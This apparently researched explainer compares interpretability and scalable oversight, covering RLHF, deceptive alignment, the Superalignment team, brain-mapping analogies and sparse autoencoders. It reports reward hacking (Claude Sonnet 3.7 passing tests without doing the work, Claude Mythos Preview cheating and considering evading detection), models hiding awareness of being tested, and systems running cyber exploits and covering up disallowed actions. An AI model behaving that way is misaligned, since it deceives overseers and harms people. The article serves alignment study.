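# Interpretability and scalable oversight compared as strategies for AI alignment

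## What are interpretability and scalable oversight?

Interpretability and scalable oversight are two research programs within AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Interpretability researchers explain a model's behavior by examining its internal workings. Researchers in scalable oversight use AI to help people evaluate AI work that is too hard, or too plentiful, for them to judge alone. Companies train their models in ways that depend on people recognizing good work, and both programs respond to this weakness.

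### Models, weights and activations

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what text should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers this way, a word or a piece of a word at a time. The program is a neural network, made of layers of simple units called neurons, after the brain cells that loosely inspired them. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called its weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the network works through a very large number of examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Programmers don't write the rules that the network ends up following.

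The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, but the activations change from one request to the next. Activations are the numbers that the network computes as it processes a particular input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as the long lists of numbers between the words going in and the words coming out. A developer can record every weight and activation exactly and still have little understanding of the model, because the numbers come without labels and nobody chose particular ones to stand for "Canada" or "this code has a bug".

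### Training on human feedback, and where it weakens

A network that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes several answers to the same request, and a person picks the best one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model's weights so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

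This worked better than its inventors expected. Jan Leike, who helped develop the method, was head of alignment at OpenAI in 2023. That year he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that people had preferred the answers of a small OpenAI model with this training to those of a model about a hundred times larger without it.

Leike nonetheless expected the method to fail as models improved, because it assumes that the person can tell which answer is better. In his example, a model writes a large program and a reviewer marks it down for every bug she finds. The developers hope the model will learn "don't write bugs", but it would earn the same marks if it learned "don't write bugs that humans find".

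The second rule arguably scores higher than the first overall. The two score equally when the reviewer catches everything. When she misses things, a model following the second rule can cut corners, and she may well prefer the result to the careful version if it looks shorter or cleaner. Leike also worried that a model would learn from the feedback which bugs people spot and which they miss, and so where it could place a security hole without anyone noticing.

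The same thing happens with plain facts. If a rater holds a false belief, she rewards the model for repeating it, which in effect trains it to make things up. If the model has learned a biology fact that the rater doesn't know, she cannot reliably reward the right answer, and the model learns to withhold such facts. Leike thought there were probably very few subjects on which the model and the rater knew exactly the same amount, and found it "kind of crazy" that the method worked as well as it did.

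Researchers use the term reward hacking for the general failure in which a model scores well on the training signal without doing what its developers wanted. This can happen even when the signal doesn't come from a person. Developers often grade code with automatic tests, and Leike wrote in a January 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved*, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was prone to getting programs past their tests without doing the job. Better graders can prevent particular hacks, but it is unclear how long that will be enough. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports the view of Christiano, one of the originators of human feedback training, that fixing hacks and improving graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person.

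### The problem that both have to solve

A model can hack its rewards without any hidden purpose, just as a student can learn to the test without plotting against the examiner. Deceptive alignment is the more worrying possibility. It means behaving well under observation while pursuing other aims. Leike told Wiblin that his job was at bottom to distinguish two systems, one that truly wants to help and one that only pretends to while people are looking. ("Wants" is shorthand here. What matters is what the system would do when nobody checks, whether or not it has anything like a human desire.)

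More checks of a model's behavior under supervision will not distinguish a helpful model from one that perfectly pretends to be helpful. An observation shifts the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other. Both models would behave well under supervision, so even a thousand clean transcripts leave the odds unchanged. An imperfect pretender would slip now and then, which is one reason to keep testing, but the pretenders that slip are less dangerous than those that don't.

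Researchers disagree about how likely training is to produce such a model. Wiblin put a case to Leike in which people catch a model lying nine times out of ten and reward it by mistake the tenth time. Some researchers expect the model to pick up a general aversion to lying, as most people do, while others expect it to learn to lie whenever it can get away with it. Leike answered that nobody knew and that people should run the experiments.

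A model can only behave differently under observation if it can tell that it is being observed, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. Some do so without mentioning it. Anthropic built a tool that translates Claude's activations into English and applied it to a coding test that checked for destructive actions, such as deleting important files. The translations showed signs that Claude suspected a test 16% of the time, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations, although Claude never wrote this suspicion down during the test. In a separate case, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the translations described thoughts about how to avoid detection. Anthropic warns that the tool sometimes invents things, and suspecting a test does not by itself mean that a model is scheming.

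Whether current models deserve this much suspicion is a matter of judgment. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) called most then-current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about their successors. Lindsey (2026) gave more reason for suspicion a year later, reporting in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and tried to cover up actions that their instructions did not allow.

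### Two questions about a model

Researchers in scalable oversight start from the work a model produces and ask how a person could tell whether it is good. Leike told Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that the term covers a portfolio of techniques for using AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks, and he called it a natural continuation of human feedback training. The reviewer in his code example still grades the program, but now an AI assistant helps her. If the assistant points to a line and says that it exposes users' passwords, she can check that claim much more easily than she could find every flaw in the program herself. Critique models do roughly this, and in debate two AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge. To the extent that the help works, the reviewer misses fewer bugs, and teaching a model "don't write bugs that humans find" comes closer to teaching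 it "don't write bugs".

Interpretability researchers want to know what happened inside the model to produce the work. They look for features, the properties and concepts that a network represents in its activations, and for circuits, the connected parts that together carry out a computation. In the code example, they would check whether the network represents the flaw that its answer leaves out. Two systems with identical outputs can differ internally, and that difference could distinguish the helper from the pretender, but only if it takes a form that people can recognize. Leike saw no reason in principle why a model should use human-like concepts, though he expected it to use some because they are useful. He also thought it would be crazy not to look. In 2023, he said, researchers knew "almost nothing" about what the reward model behind ChatGPT was responding to.

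A second, related distinction is between black-box and white-box methods. Black-box methods use only a model's outputs and written reasoning, including the chain of thought many models write before answering. White-box methods also use the model's internals. Most scalable oversight is black-box, and interpretability is white-box more or less by definition. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, worries that black-box methods will catch less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

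Some work belongs to both strategies. In 2023 Leike's colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to study the roughly 300,000 neurons of an older model, GPT-2. For each neuron, GPT-4 received samples of text with a record of how strongly the neuron had responded to each piece, and wrote an explanation of what the neuron did. It then tried to predict the neuron's responses to new text from the explanation alone, and the explanation was scored on how accurate those predictions were. One neuron responded to anything related to Canada. On average the explanations were not very good, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The study is interpretability research because it examined a network's internals. It also used the idea behind scalable oversight, since an AI did more checking than any team of people would have taken on.

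Anthropic's audits of its own models combine the two differently. According to *Alignment is not solved*, one AI system tries to provoke the model into misbehaving and another judges the transcript. Researchers then used white-box methods to estimate how much the model's awareness of being tested had improved its scores. For Claude Opus 4.5, they traced much of that awareness to one set of training data and removed that data. The resulting model was less test-aware and less misaligned. Leike's best guess was that such awareness had some effect on the scores but explained little of the improvement Anthropic had seen over 2025.

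### The Superalignment plan of 2023

The best-known attempt to combine the two strategies in one program has ended. On July 5, 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

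The team planned to build an AI system about as good as people at alignment research, make sure it was trustworthy, and have it work out how to align its successors, rather than try to align a superintelligence directly. Scalable oversight would supply the training signal on tasks that people find hard to judge. Research on generalization would examine how a model applies what it learned on tasks people can supervise to tasks they cannot. One experiment of this kind trains a strong model on a weak model's flawed labels to see whether the strong model outperforms the weak one. The team would then use automated interpretability to search the finished model for problems, and would test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that its methods caught them.

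Filan argued that a system that can do alignment research has to be creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about how AI systems go wrong. He asked whether this is already the kind of system people fear and, if they can align it, what is left for it to solve. Leike replied that the order in which models acquire skills is an empirical question, and that a system could be very useful on small, well-defined tasks without pursuing any long-run goal. Filan was not fully persuaded, since Leike also hoped to automate 99.9% of the work, and deciding what to study next is a good part of that work.

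The team ended before it could settle the argument. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised computing power. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Sutskever left the same month. Lazzaro (2024) reported in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that OpenAI had disbanded the team after less than a year and that Leike had joined Anthropic to work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research.

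Work on automated researchers continued after the team ended. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known problems, including deception and flattery of the user. The agents' best training methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, public benchmarks already measure all ten problems, so the agents could see whether a fix had worked. Chen and colleagues contrast these problems with tasks such as scalable oversight, where success is hard to measure.

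Leike reported little progress on these harder tasks in January 2026, although Anthropic had aimed its scalable oversight research at them for much of the previous year. He was more optimistic about alignment than ever, but he said the field was working "on easy mode" for as long as people can still read and understand what their models produce. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, notes that leading companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and that the people in charge may struggle to verify the oversight system itself.

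## Is an artificial network easier to understand than a brain?

Neuroscientists have spent more than a century trying to explain behavior by examining neurons, and they still cannot say how a brain does most of what it does. Interpretability researchers hope to get further and faster with artificial networks, mainly because they have better access to them. As Leike put it to Filan, AI researchers have an artificial brain and "the actually perfect brain scanner".

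### The perfect brain scanner

A language model makes one pass through its layers for each piece of text it generates, and a researcher who has the weights can record the exact activation of every neuron on every pass. She can also change any activation partway through and see how the output changes. Because the model is a file, she can run it on the same input as often as she likes or send a colleague an identical copy. Leike told Wiblin that people can also erase the system's memory and question it again to check whether its answers are consistent across situations. He called neural networks "completely open boxes" whose workings people don't understand.

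(Outsiders who can only type into a chat window have almost none of this. The argument applies to developers, and to anyone studying a model whose weights are public.)

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the first people to try to reverse-engineer neural networks systematically, had made the comparison two years earlier in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). After admitting that he knew little about neuroscience, he listed six ways in which his job was easier than a neuroscientist's. His list also includes reading and changing activations, but some of the other items are less obvious.

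One advantage of artificial networks is repetition. Image-recognition networks contain many neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of a picture and share weights, so a person who understands one understands all its copies. Olah estimated that the early stages of vision in one such network, InceptionV1, have about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough for people to study one at a time, while the main human area for early vision has about 150 million. Language models have more neurons to study. Even GPT-2, which is small and old, has roughly 300,000, which Leike's colleagues gave to GPT-4 to explain.

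Olah also pointed out that researchers can all study the same artificial network. He and his collaborators all knew that neuron 447 in a particular layer of InceptionV1 detects cars, and anyone who doubted it could check. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron in a mouse soon loses it, because probes have to come out, animals die and neurons change over time. Her colleagues can only look for a similar neuron in another mouse.

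### What maps of real brains leave out

Neuroscientists have more complete data on *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with 302 neurons, than on any other animal. They have mapped almost every connection between those neurons. Yet *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, neural activity and behavior as unresolved. Some features of the wiring do predict activity well, particularly in the circuits for movement.

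A wiring map, or connectome, shows where neurons touch, but it doesn't reliably show how strong a connection is, or even whether it excites or inhibits. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured these effects directly. They engineered worms whose neurons fire in response to light and glow when active. In 113 worms, they triggered one neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes and recorded how the others responded. They got data on 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the worm's head. In 1,310 of those pairs, or 6%, they were confident that a signal passed from one neuron to the other.

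They then simulated the same experiment using the wiring map. Pairs of neurons with a stronger predicted response tended to have a stronger real one. But across all pairs, the predictions were less accurate than assigning every pair the average response (R² was below zero). A large fraction of directly connected neurons had no measurable effect on each other. Even when the researchers had a computer choose the connection strengths and signs that best fit the measurements, without adding any connections, the fit was still poor.

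Part of the explanation is that neurons also send signals outside the wiring, by releasing chemicals that drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but many neurons responded when the researchers triggered it, including three types for which the wiring predicted no response. In mutant worms that cannot release these chemicals normally, those three responses shrank or disappeared. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way.

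The experiment has weaknesses. The engineered worms moved at a fraction of the normal speed, and the simulation relied on assumptions about timing that could be wrong. But the RID result doesn't depend on the simulation, and it is hard to see how anyone could have found it by studying the wiring more closely.

Neurons in a brain can affect each other through chemicals that drift in the surrounding fluid, but neurons in an artificial network affect each other only through the network's connections. The developer has the sign of every connection and its strength to many decimal places. Running the network on an input shows how it will respond.

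Researchers have mapped the whole brain of an adult fruit fly. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) covers roughly 100,000 neurons and 100 million synapses, the points where neurons pass signals. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports 139,255 neurons and about 2.7 million connections in a later version of the map, excluding the weakest connections. Both versions come from electron microscope images of a single dead fly, so they don't record neural activity.

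A wiring map can be more useful for predicting activity than the worm result might suggest. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) kept the fly's wiring fixed and trained the unknown values in their model so that it could detect motion. Adding this hypothesis about what the circuit is for made the wiring much more informative about neural activity.

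Without such a hypothesis, people can draw opposite conclusions from the same map. Some researchers have noted that a short path connects almost any two neurons in the fly, which could mean that signals spread easily across the whole brain. But *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) modeled how activity would change over time and found small groups of neurons that had little effect on anything outside the group. Both analyses used very detailed fly wiring data. Somebody will have to stimulate living flies to decide between them, and biologists' tools for this are still limited. According to *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, editing individual synapses in living animals at scale "remains aspirational".

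The most detailed data on a mammal's brain come from a tiny piece of mouse cortex. In 1979 Francis Crick gave "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue", together with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of something it was no use asking for. The MICrONS project, described in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025), came surprisingly close to obtaining both. Researchers showed videos to a mouse and recorded the activity of about 76,000 neurons in its visual cortex. They then removed the tissue and cut it into almost 28,000 slices, monitoring the cutting around the clock for 12 days. Five electron microscopes took about six months to image the slices, and software found 524 million synapses in the images.

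The data still has large gaps. The team recorded activity only from excitatory neurons, not inhibitory ones. The software overlooked about one synapse in nine. It also makes mistakes when it follows an axon, the long fiber that carries a neuron's output, and people have to correct these by hand. One axon can need 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week. The published data included 1,433 neurons with corrected axons, out of some 84,000 that the team had reconstructed individually. And since the tissue is dead, nobody can stimulate a mapped neuron to test an idea about it.

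Even a fully corrected map of a brain's connections would leave out some information. *In Silico*, discussing a proposal to map an entire mouse brain, warns that models built on connectivity alone could be severely limited. They would lack the properties of the ion channels that determine how each neuron fires, the direct electrical junctions between cells, and the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave.

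### The microprocessor experiment

Leike and Olah are right that artificial networks are far easier to measure than brains. It is less clear how much of neuroscience's difficulty comes from poor measurement. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried to find out by applying standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor, which people already understand completely.

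They chose the MOS 6502, a computer chip that powered the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console. An earlier team had dissolved the casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. Jonas and Kording used this map to simulate the chip as it started up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They treated the games as behaviors and the transistors as neurons. They could record every transistor at every moment and disable any one of them, so they had the equivalent of Leike's perfect scanner for the chip.

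They also knew what a good answer would look like. An electrical engineering student can explain the chip level by level. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. This unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. If the methods worked, the data should have led toward something like this description.

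Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal loses when that part is damaged. Jonas and Kording damaged each transistor in turn by fixing it in the "on" position, and checked whether each game could still draw its first frame. They found 1,560 transistors that were essential to all the games, 200 that were essential to two, and 186 that were essential to just one. Transistors in the last group do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and only one game happened to depend on each of them, so it would be a mistake to call any of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

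The recordings were misleading in much the same way. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, just as neurons in visual cortex respond to particular features of an image. Jonas and Kording picked out five that responded strongly, and knew from the chip's design that none was directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. When they averaged activity over regions of the chip, they got rhythms that looked a lot like brain waves but were a by-product of the computation. A method for sorting the transistors by their connections found several "types", although the chip physically has only one.

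Other results were true but not very useful. Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six underlying signals. Some of these closely matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. They also used Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another's future, to infer which regions influence each other. This correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. For *Pitfall*, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

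More data would not have helped Jonas and Kording, because they already had all of it. They could predict everything the chip would do in a game by running the simulation. They lacked a description of the chip in terms of registers and adders, and none of the methods they tried could produce one.

A developer is in a similar position with a language model. She can find out exactly how it responds to any prompt by trying it. But if she is worried about deception, she needs to know how the model would behave in situations nobody has thought to try, which requires an explanation that holds beyond the cases she has run.

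### Better experiments, and a better subject

Jonas and Kording blamed their approaches rather than concluding that the chip can't be understood, and they suggested what might have worked better. Their lesions were real causal experiments, but they tested whether a whole game would start, which involves nearly everything the chip can do at once. If they could have made the chip repeat the same addition, the lesions that spoiled the sum would have helped locate the adder. Theory would have helped too, because a researcher who expects to find adders can look for them. They also wanted analysis methods that explicitly search for levels of organization.

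Interpretability researchers can run cleaner experiments because they choose every input. Leike gave Filan the example of a neuron in GPT-2 that his colleagues had observed only to be active in text about Canada. To check that Canada was the cause, he said, researchers could write new text about Canada and see whether the neuron always responds, then write about similar subjects and see whether it stays inactive. They could also edit Canada out of a passage and check that the neuron switches off. Filan mentioned earlier research in which neurons that seemed to respond to one specific thing in Wikipedia text also responded to many other things in other text.

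Olah prefers an even more direct method for images, called feature visualization. The researcher starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the picture so that a chosen neuron responds more strongly. If a whole dog's head emerges, with the eyes and ears in the right places, the neuron is detecting dogs' heads. If only an eye emerges, the neuron is probably an eye detector that people had mistaken for a dog detector because dogs have eyes. The result depends somewhat on the constraints that researchers add to keep the picture recognizable. Some neuroscientists have tried a similar method on brains, optimizing the picture for an artificial network that stands in for the real neurons. Olah found this work interesting but was unsure whether it could establish causes equally well, because something in the picture might excite the stand-in without affecting the real neuron.

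These methods show what makes a neuron respond, but researchers have to intervene in the network to learn what the rest of it does with that response. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* mentions a study in which switching off certain neurons removed trees or windows from the pictures a network generated, and another in which researchers made a game-playing program unable to see one kind of enemy without impairing its other skills. In a third study, researchers rewrote a large piece of a network from scratch and inserted their version into the model.

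That last experiment comes close to meeting a demanding standard. Jonas and Kording suggest that scientists understand part of a system when they can describe its inputs, outputs and workings so accurately that an artificial component could replace it. Neuroengineers are trying to do this for some parts of the brain involved in sensation and memory. A small research team can attempt the same for a piece of an artificial network.

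A different reply to Jonas and Kording is that they chose an unusually unhelpful subject. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, points out that engineers design computers in separate layers, so the people who lay out transistors and the people who write video games don't need to think about each other's work. This makes computers easy to build and upgrade, but it also means there is little reason for any particular transistor to correspond to anything on the screen.

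Brains change gradually, through adjustments to how neurons connect and fire, and neither evolution nor learning can redesign one layer while leaving the others alone. The essay suggests that this ties the parts of a brain more closely to what the animal perceives and does. Consistent with this, neuroscientists have found single human neurons that respond to Jennifer Aniston, and they can erase specific memories in animals. This is much more than the chip experiment would lead one to expect. Training also changes an artificial network gradually, and each adjustment improves the performance of the whole. If the essay is right, networks should resemble brains more than chips in this respect, and probing them should reveal more than probing a chip does.

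This seems plausible, but the neuroscientist offers it partly as a guess and asks whether anyone has argued it more rigorously. There is also a risk of counting only the successes. People nickname the Jennifer Aniston neuron but not the many neurons that respond to nothing in particular. The transistors that seemed to respond to brightness would also have looked like a success if nobody had known how the chip worked. The essay's claims are fairly modest. Scientists can find activity in both brains and language models that tracks things in the outside world, and can sometimes change behavior by manipulating it, but they cannot explain either system as thoroughly as people can explain how turning a key starts an engine.

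### Where a network may be harder

Artificial networks could be harder to understand than brains in some ways. The most important, which Leike raised right after praising the scanner, is that training pushes a network toward efficient computations. Nothing in ordinary training rewards it for computing in a way that people can follow.

He also gave a calculation that shows how much this matters. If a single neuron in a network registered whether a piece of code was faulty, a researcher could find it by showing the network code known to be good or bad. Each example would rule out about half of the remaining neurons, so the number of examples she needed would grow only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. For a network with 300,000 neurons, about 18 examples would be enough. But networks don't work this way, as Leike said. They spread each concept over many neurons and use each neuron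 for many concepts, which lets them represent more features than they have neurons. The researcher can still read every number, but she doesn't know which combinations to look at.

Brains mix things together too, but they may be under more pressure to stay organized. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that long or widespread computations use more energy in a brain, which favors compact ones. Brain regions also specialize in roughly consistent ways, so a neuron's location gives scientists some idea of what it might be doing. But Jonas and Kording warn that this apparent tidiness may be partly an illusion, since close studies of a single region often find neurons responding in many different ways.

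Researchers also have to work out what to look for in a network. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares interpretability to reverse-engineering a compiled program, one that exists only as machine code, without the programmer's readable version. The weights correspond to the machine code and the activations to the program's memory, which a person can understand only after dividing it into variables that make sense one at a time.

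The comparison is helpful, but it can obscure an advantage that reverse engineers have. A person wrote the original program, probably using techniques that other programmers would recognize, whereas no one wrote the algorithms inside a language model. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this point in 2025 when he described AI systems as grown more than built. Because every engineer knows what an adder is, Jonas and Kording could say in hindsight that they should have searched for adders. Olah conceded in his 2021 essay that researchers don't know "the space of likely functions a neuron might perform". If they don't know the possibilities, they cannot design an experiment to choose between them.

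A network's concepts may also differ from ours, although there is some evidence of similarity. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's report from the Cosyne conference, mentions earlier findings that the lower layers of artificial networks respond to much the same things as the early stages of sensory processing in the brain. But early vision deals with edges, curves and textures, and there are arguably few sensible ways to represent those. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that a model represents honesty or helpfulness the way people do.

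Olah gave a keynote at the same conference and asked the neuroscientists for help. He argued that language models are easier to study than brains, and that if people cannot understand the models, they probably cannot understand brains either. The report accepts this but doubts that it persuaded the audience, since many neuroscientists want to understand animals in particular, and its author is "probably still more interested in worm intelligence than the superhuman variety". The argument also does not show that people will succeed in understanding the models. The methods neuroscientists use revealed little about how a microprocessor works, even though it is easier to study than a language model.

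How well people need to understand a network depends on their purpose. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that his work sometimes felt like inventing a new field, "the biology of neural networks", and that he wanted his work to show whether people should be concerned about a model. Biologists can often recognize a disease long before they can explain the healthy organism. A researcher might likewise find signs of deception in a model without being able to explain everything else it does, provided she has some idea of what deception would look like inside it.

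Complete access to an artificial network lets researchers measure everything in it, but they still need a theory to explain what they measure. *The Story So Far*, a history on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that by 2024–2025 different teams were mapping the same AI and getting different results. When two laboratories disagree about mice, the cause may be a difference in the animals or the electrodes. These teams had the same model and could read the same numbers, so their disagreement must have come from how they analyzed them. Complete access does make theories much faster to test. Randi and colleagues needed 113 worms to show how badly a wiring map predicts the activity of a few hundred neurons, whereas someone with a mistaken idea about a language model can often find out the same day.

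## What has interpretability revealed about how models work?

To explain a model, researchers must first decide what its parts are. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but around 2023 much of the field gave up on them and built tools to find better parts. Those tools have produced the best-known results in interpretability. In autumn 2026, researchers at the startup Goodfire argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon.

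A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds its own contribution to it, as velocityeleven explains in *Tracing Thought in Language Models*. Attention layers move information between tokens, so "Texas" early in a sentence can affect a word near the end. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on one token at a time. Researchers who refer to a language model's neurons usually mean the units inside these MLP layers.

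### Why one neuron can seem to mean several things

GPT-4 explained 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons well, or less than 2%, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on LessWrong. Many of the neurons were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several things with no obvious connection.

The leading explanation for this was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. On this view, each feature is a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activation across many neurons, and the directions overlap.

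Suppose a tiny network has two neurons and has to represent three features: cats, tax law and Canada. Every activation is then a point on a flat sheet, with the first neuron giving the horizontal position and the second the vertical. A sheet has room for only two perpendicular directions. The network can instead space three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart, like clock hands at twelve, four and eight:

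cats = (0, 1)  tax law = (0.87, −0.5)  Canada = (−0.87, −0.5)

A later layer tests for a feature by multiplying the activation by that feature's direction, one coordinate at a time, and adding up the results. If only the cat feature is present, its reading is 1. The readings for tax law and Canada should be 0, but they are −½, the cosine of 120 degrees, and this error is the interference.

| Features present | Activation | Reading for cats | Reading for tax law | Reading for Canada |
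|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | (0, 1) | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| Cats and tax law | (0.87, 0.5) | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many networks replace negative numbers with zero, a step known as ReLU. This removes the interference completely when only one feature is present. When two are present, the readings still pick out the right ones, but at half strength. When all three are present, the directions cancel out and every reading is zero.

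The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. Suppose there are three features that occur independently. If each appears in 1% of tokens, then about 1% of the tokens with any of these features have at least two. If each appears in half of all tokens, the figure is 57%. Most concepts are rare in ordinary text, so a language model could represent a great many of them this way. Tiny networks trained on artificial data do pack features together when the features are rare.

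A researcher who looked only at the first neuron would see its activation rise for tax law and fall for Canada. She would conclude that it has two unrelated functions and miss that the network represents cats.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network is using superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and only two features to represent, and the features lie along the diagonals of the plane whose axes are the neurons. Both neurons would respond to both features, but the features would not interfere because their directions are perpendicular. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes this case and two others like it.

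### Sparse autoencoders

If a network does use superposition, researchers have to unpack it before they can read it. The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few candidate features. In a common version, it takes a list of activations x and computes

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

and training makes the following loss as small as possible:

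loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first line is the encoder. The table of weights E has a row for each candidate feature, b shifts each result up or down, and ReLU turns negative results into zeros. The output f gives the strength of each feature. There are usually many more features than activations. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activations from the features. Each column of D is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, then adds up the results and a constant c.

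The first term of the loss is the squared difference between the real activations and the reconstruction. The second term charges for every unit of feature strength, and λ sets the price. Without this charge, the SAE would have no reason to prefer a simple description. In the two-neuron example, "cats at strength 1" rebuilds the activation (0, 1) perfectly, but so does "cats at 2, tax law at 1 and Canada at 1", because the three directions cancel out. The second description costs four times as much. (Developers also have to fix the length of each direction. Otherwise the SAE could avoid the charge by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.)

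The sparsity penalty always makes the SAE's reconstruction a little too weak. If a feature's true strength is 1 and λ is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the SAE outputs 0.95. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features instead.

To work out what a feature means, a person or another language model usually reads the texts that activate it and gives it a label, according to the blogger Goedecke. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained an SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

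Such results can make an SAE look more complete than it is. One check is to replace the real activations with the reconstruction x̂ and measure how well the model still predicts text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that doing this at a single layer, even with the best SAEs of the time, usually reduced a model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Circuits run through several layers, so studying them this way could reduce performance further.

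Bushnaq suspected that many people outside the field didn't realize this because papers report the damage on a misleading scale. They usually report the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Each further reduction in loss takes more computing power than the last, so an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes much more training than an increase from 4.5 to 5.0.

Leo Gao of OpenAI largely agreed with Bushnaq. His team had reported that substituting an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 made it perform about as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power. Nanda also agreed, but warned that converting losses into computing power is difficult and that nobody knew how to measure an SAE's quality well. The features an SAE misses could include the rare ones that safety researchers are looking for.

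Interpretability methods can also find features that mean nothing. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in emotional situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that SAEs, probes and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

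One possible reason is that text already has structure, and a random network preserves some of it. A feature that responds to French might show only that French looks different from English. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and to say how uncertain they are. The evidence for the bridge feature is more convincing than a label alone, because changing the feature changed what the model wrote.

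SAEs are also unwieldy. Anthropic still used them in 2026 to investigate worrying transcripts, but Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern syntax or individual word choices. Der and colleagues tried averaging the residual stream over each conversational turn and training an SAE on the averages.

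In one example, a model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, when the correct answer is 88. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about numbers and arithmetic, while the new SAE's strongest feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A judge model rated the averaged features as the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But averaged features lose some detail. The judge could pick the right turn out of ten 95% of the time with ordinary features, compared with 74% with averaged ones.

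### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show how the model got from one to the next. As velocityeleven puts it, SAEs break down what is in the residual stream, and attribution graphs trace what wrote it. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

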